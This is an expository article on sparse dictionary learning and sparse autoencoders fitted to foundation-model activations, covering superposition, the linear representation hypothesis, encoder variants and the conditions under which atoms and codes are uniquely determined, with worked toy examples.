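# Sparse dictionary learning on foundation-model activations: coherent atoms, dense concepts and the fit of the sparse-coding model

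## What does it mean to describe activations by a sparse code?

Sparse dictionary learning methods describe each item in a data set as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large collection, which they learn from the data. The elements are called atoms, and the collection is called a dictionary. The methods grew out of work on natural images in the 1990s. Since about 2023, they have been applied to the internal states of foundation models, the large neural networks for text and images that many applications build on. Researchers hope that each atom will match something a person can recognise. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes the weights in one pass and rebuilds the internal state from them.

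In the theory behind these methods, atoms should point in nearly perpendicular directions, and each should be active only rarely. But dictionaries fitted to the activations of real models contain clusters of similar atoms, pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions, and atoms that are active on much of the data. It is an open question how much of this comes from the models and how much from the fitting.

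### Activations as vectors

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches of fixed size and treats each patch as a token. Both kinds of model turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector stays the same length in every layer, with 768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's three vision transformers and 1,280 in the largest.

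In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to this vector and does not replace it. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If h₀ is the vector for the bare token, the total after layer ℓ is

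h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ).

The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Most of the dictionaries discussed here describe activations from the residual stream.

Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 17th number in an activation vector to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead. The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposite ones.

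Principal component analysis is the standard way to pick directions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation orthogonal to the first, and so on. In n dimensions it yields at most n components, and a typical data point has some amount of nearly every one. Sparse coding can use more than n directions, and they need not be orthogonal, but it must represent each data point with only a few of them.

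### From natural images to neural networks

The approach goes back to 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They conjectured that a small number of descriptors out of a large set suffices for any given natural image. They wrote an image patch I as a sum of basis functions φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and searched for the functions and coefficients that minimise

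E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the outer sum in the first term runs over pixels. That term measures reconstruction error. The other is a cost S, for instance the absolute value, that is lower when a few coefficients carry the load than when many share it; λ sets the balance and σ the scale.

On artificial images built from known sparse components, the algorithm recovered the components, including a set that was not orthogonal. On 16×16 patches of outdoor photographs, it learned 192 functions that were localised, oriented edges, much like the patterns the cortical cells respond to, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The principal components of such patches spread over the whole patch, and most don't resemble the response patterns of any known cell. The following year, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the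 case where there are more functions than the images have effective dimensions, so the functions must overlap.

A single neuron in a neural network, meaning one coordinate of a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs,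 with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why absence helps by working out in full a simple case with two features in one dimension. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h returns the first feature and a ReLU applied to −h returns the second, except when both features are present, since h is then 0 and both look absent. That happens with probability p², and the ReLU readings recover a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear reading recovers 50% at any p. Features can therefore overlap with little error when they rarely occur together and are read out non-linearly.

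Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with n. A network whose features are rare could therefore, in principle, store far more features than it has dimensions, and its activations would then suit sparse coding. It is less certain whether real networks do this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Four years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons for all of them.

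### The equation and its conditions

Applied to activations, the sparse-coding model is

x ≈ Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Here x is an activation, a vector of n numbers. The columns d₁, …, d_m of the matrix D are the atoms, each with unit norm. The code z lists how much of each atom goes into this activation, and most entries of z are zero. The offset b is the same for every activation. In a sparse autoencoder, a latent is a coordinate of z together with its atom and the encoder weights that determine its value. How to find D and z, and when the data determine them uniquely, are separate questions with their own literature.

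The equation alone asks for very little. With enough atoms and no limit on the code, it can fit anything. The content lies in the restrictions, which Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, set out as a definition of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Adapted to the notation above, it requires an exact decomposition x = Dz under three conditions:

- Overcompleteness: m ≫ n. There are many more atoms than dimensions.
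- Quasi-orthogonality: μ(D) = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| ≤ ε, where the maximum runs over all pairs of different atoms.
- Sparsity: ‖z‖₀ ≤ k ≪ m, where ‖z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of z.

μ(D) is the mutual coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. An overcomplete dictionary cannot have ε = 0, so some overlap is part of the hypothesis. Because μ is a maximum, one pair of near-duplicate atoms would be enough to push it close to 1, however many other pairs there are. The dictionary that Fel and colleagues fitted to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, has 32,000 atoms for activations of 768 dimensions, which makes about 512 million pairs. The definition also leaves ε and k open, so a measurement can contradict the hypothesis only after someone has chosen values for them.

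Other papers use the same name for a weaker claim. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) require only that an activation be approximately a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of an interpretable property. They set no condition on angles or on how many properties are present at once, and they argue that there is reason for features that tend to occur together not to be orthogonal. A dictionary with many similar atoms is therefore a problem for the three-condition version but not for their definition. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best representation for all concepts, from a weak one, in which they work for some. From here on, LRH refers to the three-condition version.

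The L0 of a code, ‖z‖₀, is the number of latents active on a token, and papers usually report its average over tokens. The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Average L0 equals the sum of all the densities. If 8 of 32,000 atoms are active per token, as in the DINOv2 study, the average density is 0.025%. A latent that is active on more than 10% of tokens, a common threshold for "dense", has more than 400 times the average density.

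A limit on L0 does not stop individual atoms from being dense. An atom active on every token takes up one of the eight places each time, and the code still meets the sparsity condition. Fel and colleagues found three atoms that fire across their whole data set. The case for superposition requires individual features to be rare, in addition to a low L0, because features that overlap interfere less when they are rarely active.

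### Three atoms in a plane

A small example shows how much depends on the rules for the code. Take n = 2 and m = 3, with unit-length atoms at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Every pair of atoms has cosine −1/2, so the mutual coherence is 1/2. No three atoms in a plane can have lower coherence, because among any three lines through a point in the plane, two meet at 60 degrees or less. The atoms also sum to zero, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0.

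Now suppose that an activation contains one unit each of the concepts behind d₁ and d₂. Then

x = d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2) = −d₃.

The three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same number t to every coefficient leaves x unchanged. The codes that rebuild x exactly are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any t. If coefficients can be negative, the sparsest code is (0, 0, −1), at t = −1, with an L0 of 1. If they must be nonnegative, t must be at least 0, and the sparsest code is (1, 1, 0), with an L0 of 2.

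So a search for the sparsest signed code returns a negative amount of a concept that had no part in producing x, while the non-negative search returns the right pair. If the activation really had contained "minus one unit of d₃", the signed search would have been correct. We can't distinguish the two cases from x alone. Olshausen and Field allowed coefficients of either sign, but sparse autoencoders usually compute theirs with a ReLU or a similar function and allow only non-negative values.

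A non-negative code can describe −d₃ with a single atom only if the dictionary contains −d₃. Adding this atom lowers the L0 for x to 1 but raises the mutual coherence to its maximum of 1, because d₃ and −d₃ are antipodal. When a model uses both ends of one axis, for instance for left and right, there can thus be a good reason for a non-negative dictionary to violate the quasi-orthogonality condition.

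The same three atoms also show when superposition fails. Shi and colleagues read the features back by taking the inner product of x with each atom and applying a ReLU. This is exact when one feature is active. For x = d₁ + d₂ it gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), which identifies the right atoms but halves their coefficients. When all three features are equally active, x is zero, so no method can distinguish it from an activation with no active features.

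### Three separate claims

A sparse code can be a good description of a model's activations in at least three senses. Sums of a few atoms may reconstruct the activations well, a person may be able to say what the atoms stand for, or the model itself may store and use its information in this form. Researchers often conflate these claims, though different evidence bears on each.

Reconstruction is measured by the share of activation variance that the rebuilt vectors capture at a given L0, and the method does fairly well on this measure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 atoms active on an average token. The DINOv2 dictionary explains over 88% with 8 active atoms.

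A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations as sparse sums of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more frequent than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. Because these data were sparse sums by construction, a poor match between atoms and true directions does not refute sparse coding as a model of the data.

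Researchers assess *interpretability* by looking at which inputs activate a latent. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had fitted the dictionary on text alone. To go beyond hand-picked cases, researchers have a language model describe each latent and then score how well the description fits the latent's activity.

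Sparse autoencoders can score well on such tests even when the underlying model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fitted them to transformers with random weights and got scores surprisingly close to those for trained models. One possible explanation is that a random network passes on sparse structure already present in the text, and the latents pick that up. An interpretable atom may therefore reflect the input more than anything the model has learned to do with it.

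The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) claims that the model itself stores and uses concepts as directions in its activations. Observing activations alone cannot settle this. Testing it requires changing the amount of one atom in an activation, letting the model run on, and checking whether its output changes as the interpretation of that atom predicts. Templeton and colleagues did this and steered the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their interpretations of the atoms. I think this is real evidence that those directions affect the output.

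It does not show that the model works with this particular set of directions. Korznikov and colleagues also fitted autoencoders to real language models while holding the atoms or the encoder weights at or near random values. On a test of targeted edits to what the model recalls, these versions scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Shi and colleagues therefore split the claim into narrower questions, including whether the fitted directions are the ones that generated the activations, whether the model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and whether the account predicts the results of interventions not used to fit it. A positive answer to one does not guarantee a positive answer to the others. Templeton and colleagues concede that they lack rigorous methods for testing whether their atoms capture the model's computation.

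Coherence and density are measurements on a fitted dictionary and its codes. They are evidence about the foundation model only to the extent that the fitted atoms correspond to directions it uses, so the details of the fitting procedure matter a lot.

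## How is a dictionary fitted to a model's activations?

Researchers run the model on a large body of text or images, record its activation at one layer for every token, and train the dictionary on these records. The choice of layer limits what they can find. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected abstract features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues went deeper, to three-quarters of the way through OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted a late layer that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They also cut their text into stretches of 64 tokens, which they say may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

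### Scale, size and sparsity

Some activations are much longer vectors than others, and a squared-error loss gives the long ones more weight. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions n. This keeps the differences in length between tokens. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each activation's coordinates and then scaled the activation to length 1, so that every token counts equally. Atoms then cannot represent anything the model encodes only in length. This may lose little information, because the model's layers normalise the residual stream before reading from it.

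The learned offset vector b completes the centring. Gao and colleagues started it at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled activations.

Researchers must also choose the number of atoms m and the level of sparsity. They can't choose either by minimizing reconstruction error alone, since it generally falls when they allow more atoms or more active ones. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the limit, if atoms are packed densely enough, one active atom per token can reconstruct everything perfectly, but the dictionary then reveals no structure. In practice, researchers choose them according to their computing budget. Templeton and colleagues measured how the training loss fell with computation in smaller runs and used the trend to divide their budget between more latents and more training steps. The chosen m therefore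 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many concepts the model has.

### The standard autoencoder

The basic sparse autoencoder computes a code and a reconstruction as

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),
x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder is an affine map (a matrix W and a vector of biases c) followed by a ReLU. A latent's row of W and its atom need not be parallel. Training adjusts W, D, b and c by gradient descent to minimise the average over activations of

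‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with ‖dᵢ‖ = 1 for every atom.

‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Penalising the L0 of the code would be more direct, but L0 is a count of the nonzero coefficients, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty pushes every positive coefficient down at the same rate, and the ones that contribute little to the reconstruction reach zero.

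Unless atom lengths are fixed or included in the penalty, training could drive the penalty towards zero without making any code sparser. For example, multiplying an atom by 10 and dividing its coefficients by 10 doesn't change the product zᵢdᵢ or the reconstruction, but it cuts the penalty on that latent to a tenth. Gao and colleagues rescale the atoms to unit length after every training step. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and penalise zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which stays the same when an atom grows and its coefficients shrink by the same factor.

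The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x − b is a times one atom. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so with λ = 1 a coefficient that should be 3 comes out as 2.5. Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by keeping the set of active latents fixed and re-optimising only their coefficients. The coefficients of ReLU autoencoders rose on average.

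### Latents that never fire

If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every token, its gradient is zero and training on the loss above cannot revive it. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries and found that 2% of latents were dead in the one with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents.

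Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, so they used two. They initialized each encoder row parallel to its atom, so that a latent at first responds to the same direction that it writes. They also added a second loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the current error x − x̂. The reconstruction uses the dead latents closest to activating (typically 512), and its squared error is added to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. In their largest dictionary, 7% of the 16 million latents ended up dead.

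### Variants of the sparsity rule

A TopK autoencoder drops the L1 penalty. It computes W(x − b), keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, which fixes L0 in advance and avoids shrinkage. At equal L0, Gao and colleagues got lower reconstruction error from TopK than from ReLU, and the gap grew with dictionary size. But a comma gets as many active latents as a word that carries much more meaning. The code also depends on the k used in training, so keeping many more latents afterwards makes the error substantially worse.

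BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, relaxes the rule by keeping the B·k largest coefficients across a batch of B tokens, so L0 averages k but varies from token to token. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens.

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θᵢ, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The number of active latents can again vary. The usual penalty is on L0 itself, so it doesn't shrink the active values. The jump has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one (a "straight-through estimator").

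All of these produce non-negative codes. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that this splits a two-sided concept, such as male and female, between two latents. Its AbsTopK rule keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one latent can represent both ends of a concept. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) develops a signed version of JumpReLU.

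Evidence is mixed on whether signs help reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues trained dictionaries on four language models and found lower error with AbsTopK than with TopK at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 30–40% lower error on artificial data but higher error on activations from real language and vision models, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. Comparisons at equal L0 are also not quite fair, because a signed code can choose the sign of each active latent.

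### Variants of the dictionary

Two other variants change what the atoms must do, and one can combine them with any of the sparsity rules. A Matryoshka autoencoder, proposed by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues in 2025, puts the latents in a fixed order and requires nested groups of them to reconstruct the activation alone. With group sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, the reconstruction loss is

Σⱼ ‖x − b − D₁:ₘⱼ z₁:ₘⱼ‖²,

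where the subscript 1:mⱼ means the first mⱼ atoms or coefficients. The earliest latents appear in every term and have to be useful without the later ones, which encourages them to take on general concepts and leaves detail to the rest.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, also in 2025. An ordinary atom can point in a direction far from any activation that the model ever produces. In the archetypal version, each atom is a weighted average of real activations aⱼ,

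dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1,

so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A relaxed version lets atoms stray a small, bounded distance outside it. The aim was dictionaries that change less when one repeats the training.

### Solving for each code separately

The older approach has no encoder. For each activation, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the non-negative code that minimises

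Q(z; x) = ½‖x − b − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

To learn the dictionary as well, one alternates: find the codes for the current D, then improve D for those codes.

The basic search algorithm, ISTA (iterative shrinkage-thresholding), starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← S(z + μDᵀ(x − b − Dz)), where S(u)ᵢ = max(uᵢ − μλ, 0).

The vector x − b − Dz is the residual, the part of the activation that the current code does not explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its inner product with each atom. The step adds μ times each inner product to the matching coefficient, and S then lowers all coefficients by μλ and sets any that are then negative to zero. The step size μ must be small enough, and the limit depends on the dictionary. If coefficients may also be negative, S lowers their absolute values instead.

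FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum. It takes each step from a point y that lies a little beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change. Starting from y⁽¹⁾ = z⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and q₁ = 1, it computes for t = 1, 2, …

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = S(y⁽ᵗ⁾ + μDᵀ(x − b − Dy⁽ᵗ⁾)),
qₜ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4qₜ²))/2,
y⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = z⁽ᵗ⁾ + ((qₜ − 1)/qₜ₊₁)(z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

The guaranteed distance from the minimum of Q falls in proportion to 1/t² with FISTA, against 1/t with ISTA.

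In the example of three atoms at 120 degrees, let x = d₁ + d₂, b = 0 and μ = 1, with a negligible λ. The first ISTA step gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same half-strength code that inner products and a ReLU gave before, and leaves half of x as residual. Repeating the step gives (3/4, 3/4, 0), then (7/8, 7/8, 0), and the codes approach the correct (1, 1, 0).

Zhu and colleagues show that the encoder of a sparse autoencoder has the same form as the first ISTA step. Starting from z = 0 with μ = 1, ISTA computes S(Dᵀx − Dᵀb). Replacing Dᵀ with a free matrix W and −Dᵀb with a free bias gives a ReLU encoder. A fixed penalty λ for each active latent gives JumpReLU instead, because keeping a value u adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds u²/2 in reconstruction error, so the best rule keeps u when it exceeds √(2λ). In the same way, a hard limit of k active, non-negative latents gives TopK.

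### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, adds atoms one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use the following version. Start with the residual r = x − b and an empty code, and repeat T times:

1. Find the atom dⱼ with the largest inner product with r.
2. Add that inner product, dⱼ·r, to the coefficient zⱼ.
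3. Subtract (dⱼ·r)dⱼ from r.

Each round reduces ‖r‖² by (dⱼ·r)² and leaves r orthogonal to the atom just used. But r may not be orthogonal to atoms from earlier rounds, so an atom can be chosen again and L0 can be less than T.

With the same three atoms and x = d₁ + d₂, d₁ and d₂ tie for the largest inner product with x. Suppose the algorithm takes d₁, with coefficient 1/2. The inner products of the residual with the three atoms are then (0, 3/4, −3/4), so the algorithm next takes d₂, with coefficient 3/4. Two rounds explain 81% of the squared length of x and four explain 99%, as the code approaches (1, 1, 0). Mallat and Zhang's original rule takes the largest *absolute* inner product. It would pick d₃ with coefficient −1 and stop after one round, which gives the sparsest signed code.

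In the matching-pursuit autoencoder (MP-SAE) of Costa and colleagues, each of these T rounds is a layer of a network. Every layer uses the same dictionary D, which also serves as the decoder, so there is no encoder matrix and the model has about half as many parameters as a standard autoencoder with the same number of atoms. Training adjusts D to reduce the error of the final reconstruction.

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the method reconstructed better than four one-pass autoencoders at every sparsity level tested. With 10 active atoms, its error kept falling as the dictionary grew, while the others' errors levelled off. It can also run for more or fewer rounds than in training, and each extra round can only reduce the error. However, MNIST images are far simpler than a language model's activations.

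Each round takes a linear inner product, but with a residual that depends on the atoms already chosen. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a fuller account of the same method, argues that this gives access to features that no single linear reading of x could isolate. A one-pass encoder scores all atoms at once with Dᵀ(x − b), so every active atom contributes to the score of every atom it overlaps with. Costa and colleagues argue that such encoders therefore favour nearly orthogonal atoms. Matching pursuit loosens this constraint by subtracting an atom's contribution before it scores the others again, and the dictionaries it learned were more coherent.

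### The amortisation gap

Iterative search takes a lot of compute. One ISTA step takes about as much as one pass through an encoder, because both multiply a vector by a matrix with m × n entries, and a search may take dozens or hundreds of steps. The search must also be repeated for every activation, and Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. An encoder avoids these separate searches by learning one rule for all activations. Statisticians call this amortised inference.

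The amortisation gap is what this costs in the quality of the codes. If f(x) is the encoder's code and the dictionary is fixed, one can write it as

gap = average over x of [Q(f(x); x) − min_z Q(z; x)].

The gap is never negative. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that it is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. Some papers measure the gap by how well the codes match the true ones in artificial data. This is a different quantity, because if the dictionary is wrong, even the minimiser of Q can be far from the true code.

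*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap cannot be zero when codes may have any k active entries (k at least 2), there are more atoms than dimensions, and the dictionary keeps different sparse codes distinguishable. Under these conditions, an encoder made of a linear map and a simple non-linearity cannot recover every code correctly, even though a better algorithm could.

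The example of three atoms in the plane shows why. The first latent should equal 1 at d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. An active ReLU latent is an affine function of x, w·x + c. It must have the same value at d₁ and d₁ + d₂, so w·d₂ = 0, and likewise w·d₃ = 0. Since d₂ and d₃ span the plane, w must be zero and the latent is 1 everywhere, including at x = d₂, where it should be 0. No choice of weights avoids this, and JumpReLU doesn't help because it also passes active values through unchanged.

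The theorem requires the encoder to handle every possible sparse combination. Real activations may use only a small share of them, and an encoder can then do much better than the worst case. But Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that an encoder learns which concepts tend to occur together in its training data, so it can fail when the data change to include new combinations of familiar concepts. A search that starts afresh for each activation depends only on the activation and the dictionary.

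Replacing the encoder with a search after training, while keeping the learned atoms, easily removes the gap, but the benefit seems limited. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) summarises experiments by Sun and colleagues in which extra ISTA steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents predicted known concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that wrong atoms are the larger problem. A search cannot correct these atoms, but the encoder may have helped to make them wrong, because training fits the atoms to the codes that the encoder produces.

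### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, connect an encoder's form to the geometry of the concepts its latents can pick out. They start from the fact that the usual non-linearities are projections, which replace a vector with the nearest point in some set. ReLU finds the nearest vector with no negative entries, and TopK finds the nearest such vector with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function, and the step function is also a projection up to a shift.

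The set determines the region of activation space where a latent can be active, which the paper calls the latent's receptive field. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever w·x exceeds some value, so its receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k highest. Moving x in a straight line away from the offset b multiplies all the scores by the same number and keeps their order, so the receptive field is a union of pyramids with their tips at b.

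A latent can be active on one concept and nothing else only if the concept's activations fit such a region. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, this requires that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. With TopK, it requires that concepts differ in angle and, since k is fixed, that they all need about the same number of dimensions. Every encoder therefore corresponds to an assumption about how the model arranges its concepts, which is the duality in the paper's subtitle.

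Hindupur and colleagues tested this first on six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distance 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so no straight line can separate a near cluster from all three far ones. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on all of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

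They also built an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. It scores latents by the distance from x to learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane and had the most class-specific latents on DINOv2 activations.

In these tests, each point belongs to exactly one cluster, and each cluster is a concept. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this focus on mutually exclusive concepts, whereas sparse coding adds several concepts together. The argument also covers only single latents, and a concept that no single latent isolates may still be recoverable from several together.

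I think the main point still holds for sums. With the three atoms in the plane, the correct non-negative code includes d₁ whenever x lies within 120 degrees of it, which is a wedge of 240 degrees. A ReLU latent is active on a half-plane, so it must miss part of the wedge or fire outside it, and this mismatch is another instance of the amortisation gap.

### Settings for text and for images

The same methods run on both kinds of model, but with very different settings.

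| Study | Model | Length of activation | Atoms | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small (text) | 768 | 131,072 in many runs | 32 in many runs |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet (text) | not disclosed | 1 to 34 million | under 300 on average |
| Fel, Wang and colleagues | DINOv2 (images) | 768 | 32,000 | 8 |
| Hindupur and colleagues | DINOv2 (images) | 768 | 200 | varied |

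The last dictionary has 200 atoms for 768 dimensions, so it is not overcomplete and doesn't meet the first condition of the LRH. It is more a test of encoders on a small set of image classes than an attempt to list what DINOv2 represents.

The amount of distinct data differs even more. Templeton and colleagues went through their text once. Hindupur and colleagues made 50 passes over roughly 4 million activations, from about 15,000 images with 261 tokens each. They fitted one dictionary to all of these tokens, including a class token, which summarises the whole image, and a few register tokens, which correspond to no patch.

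Researchers set the number of active atoms, directly through k or indirectly through λ, so the counts of 8 for images and 32 or 300 for text don't establish that images have sparser codes. The studies also differ in layer, scaling and the share of variance explained.

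## When do the data determine the atoms and the codes?

Training returns one dictionary and one code for each activation, but other dictionaries and codes may fit just as well. If so, the atoms that researchers inspect partly reflect chance. How likely this is depends largely on how much the atoms overlap. The mathematics is simplest when the dictionary is known and only the codes are unknown.

### Atoms that can replace each other

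Take four atoms in a plane,

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5,

and the activation x = (1, 1). It equals d₁ + d₂, but it also equals 0.745d₃ + 0.745d₄. Both codes are non-negative, have an L0 of 2 and rebuild x exactly. An L1 penalty would choose d₃ and d₄, because their coefficients have the smaller sum, even if the model had used d₁ and d₂.

Imperfect reconstruction also makes the atoms harder to determine. Replacing an atom with another at cosine similarity 0.99 introduces a squared error of only 2% of the squared length of the atom's contribution. The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained, easily enough to hide such a change.

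If coefficients can be negative, similar atoms can also cancel. With d = (1, 0) and d′ = (0.995, 0.1), the vector (0, 1) is about 10d′ − 9.95d, so two atoms that point almost the same way can represent a direction perpendicular to d. Turning d′ slightly changes which direction they can reach. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* that without a limit on overlap between atoms, an arbitrarily small change to the atoms can change the error on some data point by a fixed amount.

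### How many active atoms are safe?

Suppose two codes z and z′ have at most k active atoms each and give the same activation under the dictionary D. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So every code with up to k active atoms is unique exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so the condition is spark > 2k. Three atoms at 120 degrees in a plane have a spark of 3, so codes are unique with one active atom but not with two.

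Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible. In 2003, Donoho and Elad gave a condition that needs only the mutual coherence μ. Codes with k active atoms are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To see why, consider the Gram matrix of 2k atoms, which lists their inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, and each row has 2k − 1 other entries of size at most μ. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue is within (2k − 1)μ of 1, so the smallest is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. If this bound is positive, the atoms are linearly independent, and solving for k gives the condition.

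The coherence of m unit vectors in n dimensions cannot be arbitrarily low. Welch showed in 1974 that

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

The eigenvalues of the full m × m Gram matrix sum to m, and at most n of them are non-zero, so its squared entries sum to at least m²/n. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − n)/n for the other m(m − 1) entries. Their average square is therefore at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), and so is their largest square. A Grassmannian frame is a set of vectors with the lowest coherence possible for its size. It reaches the Welch bound only if all pairs have the same absolute cosine, as the three atoms at 120 degrees do.

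For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound is √(31,232/24,575,232) ≈ 0.036. At that coherence the condition becomes k < 14.5, so even an ideal dictionary of this size guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most 14 active atoms. Adding atoms does not loosen the condition, because the bound rises towards 1/√768. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, with 32 active atoms in 768 dimensions, could not have met the condition with any choice of atoms.

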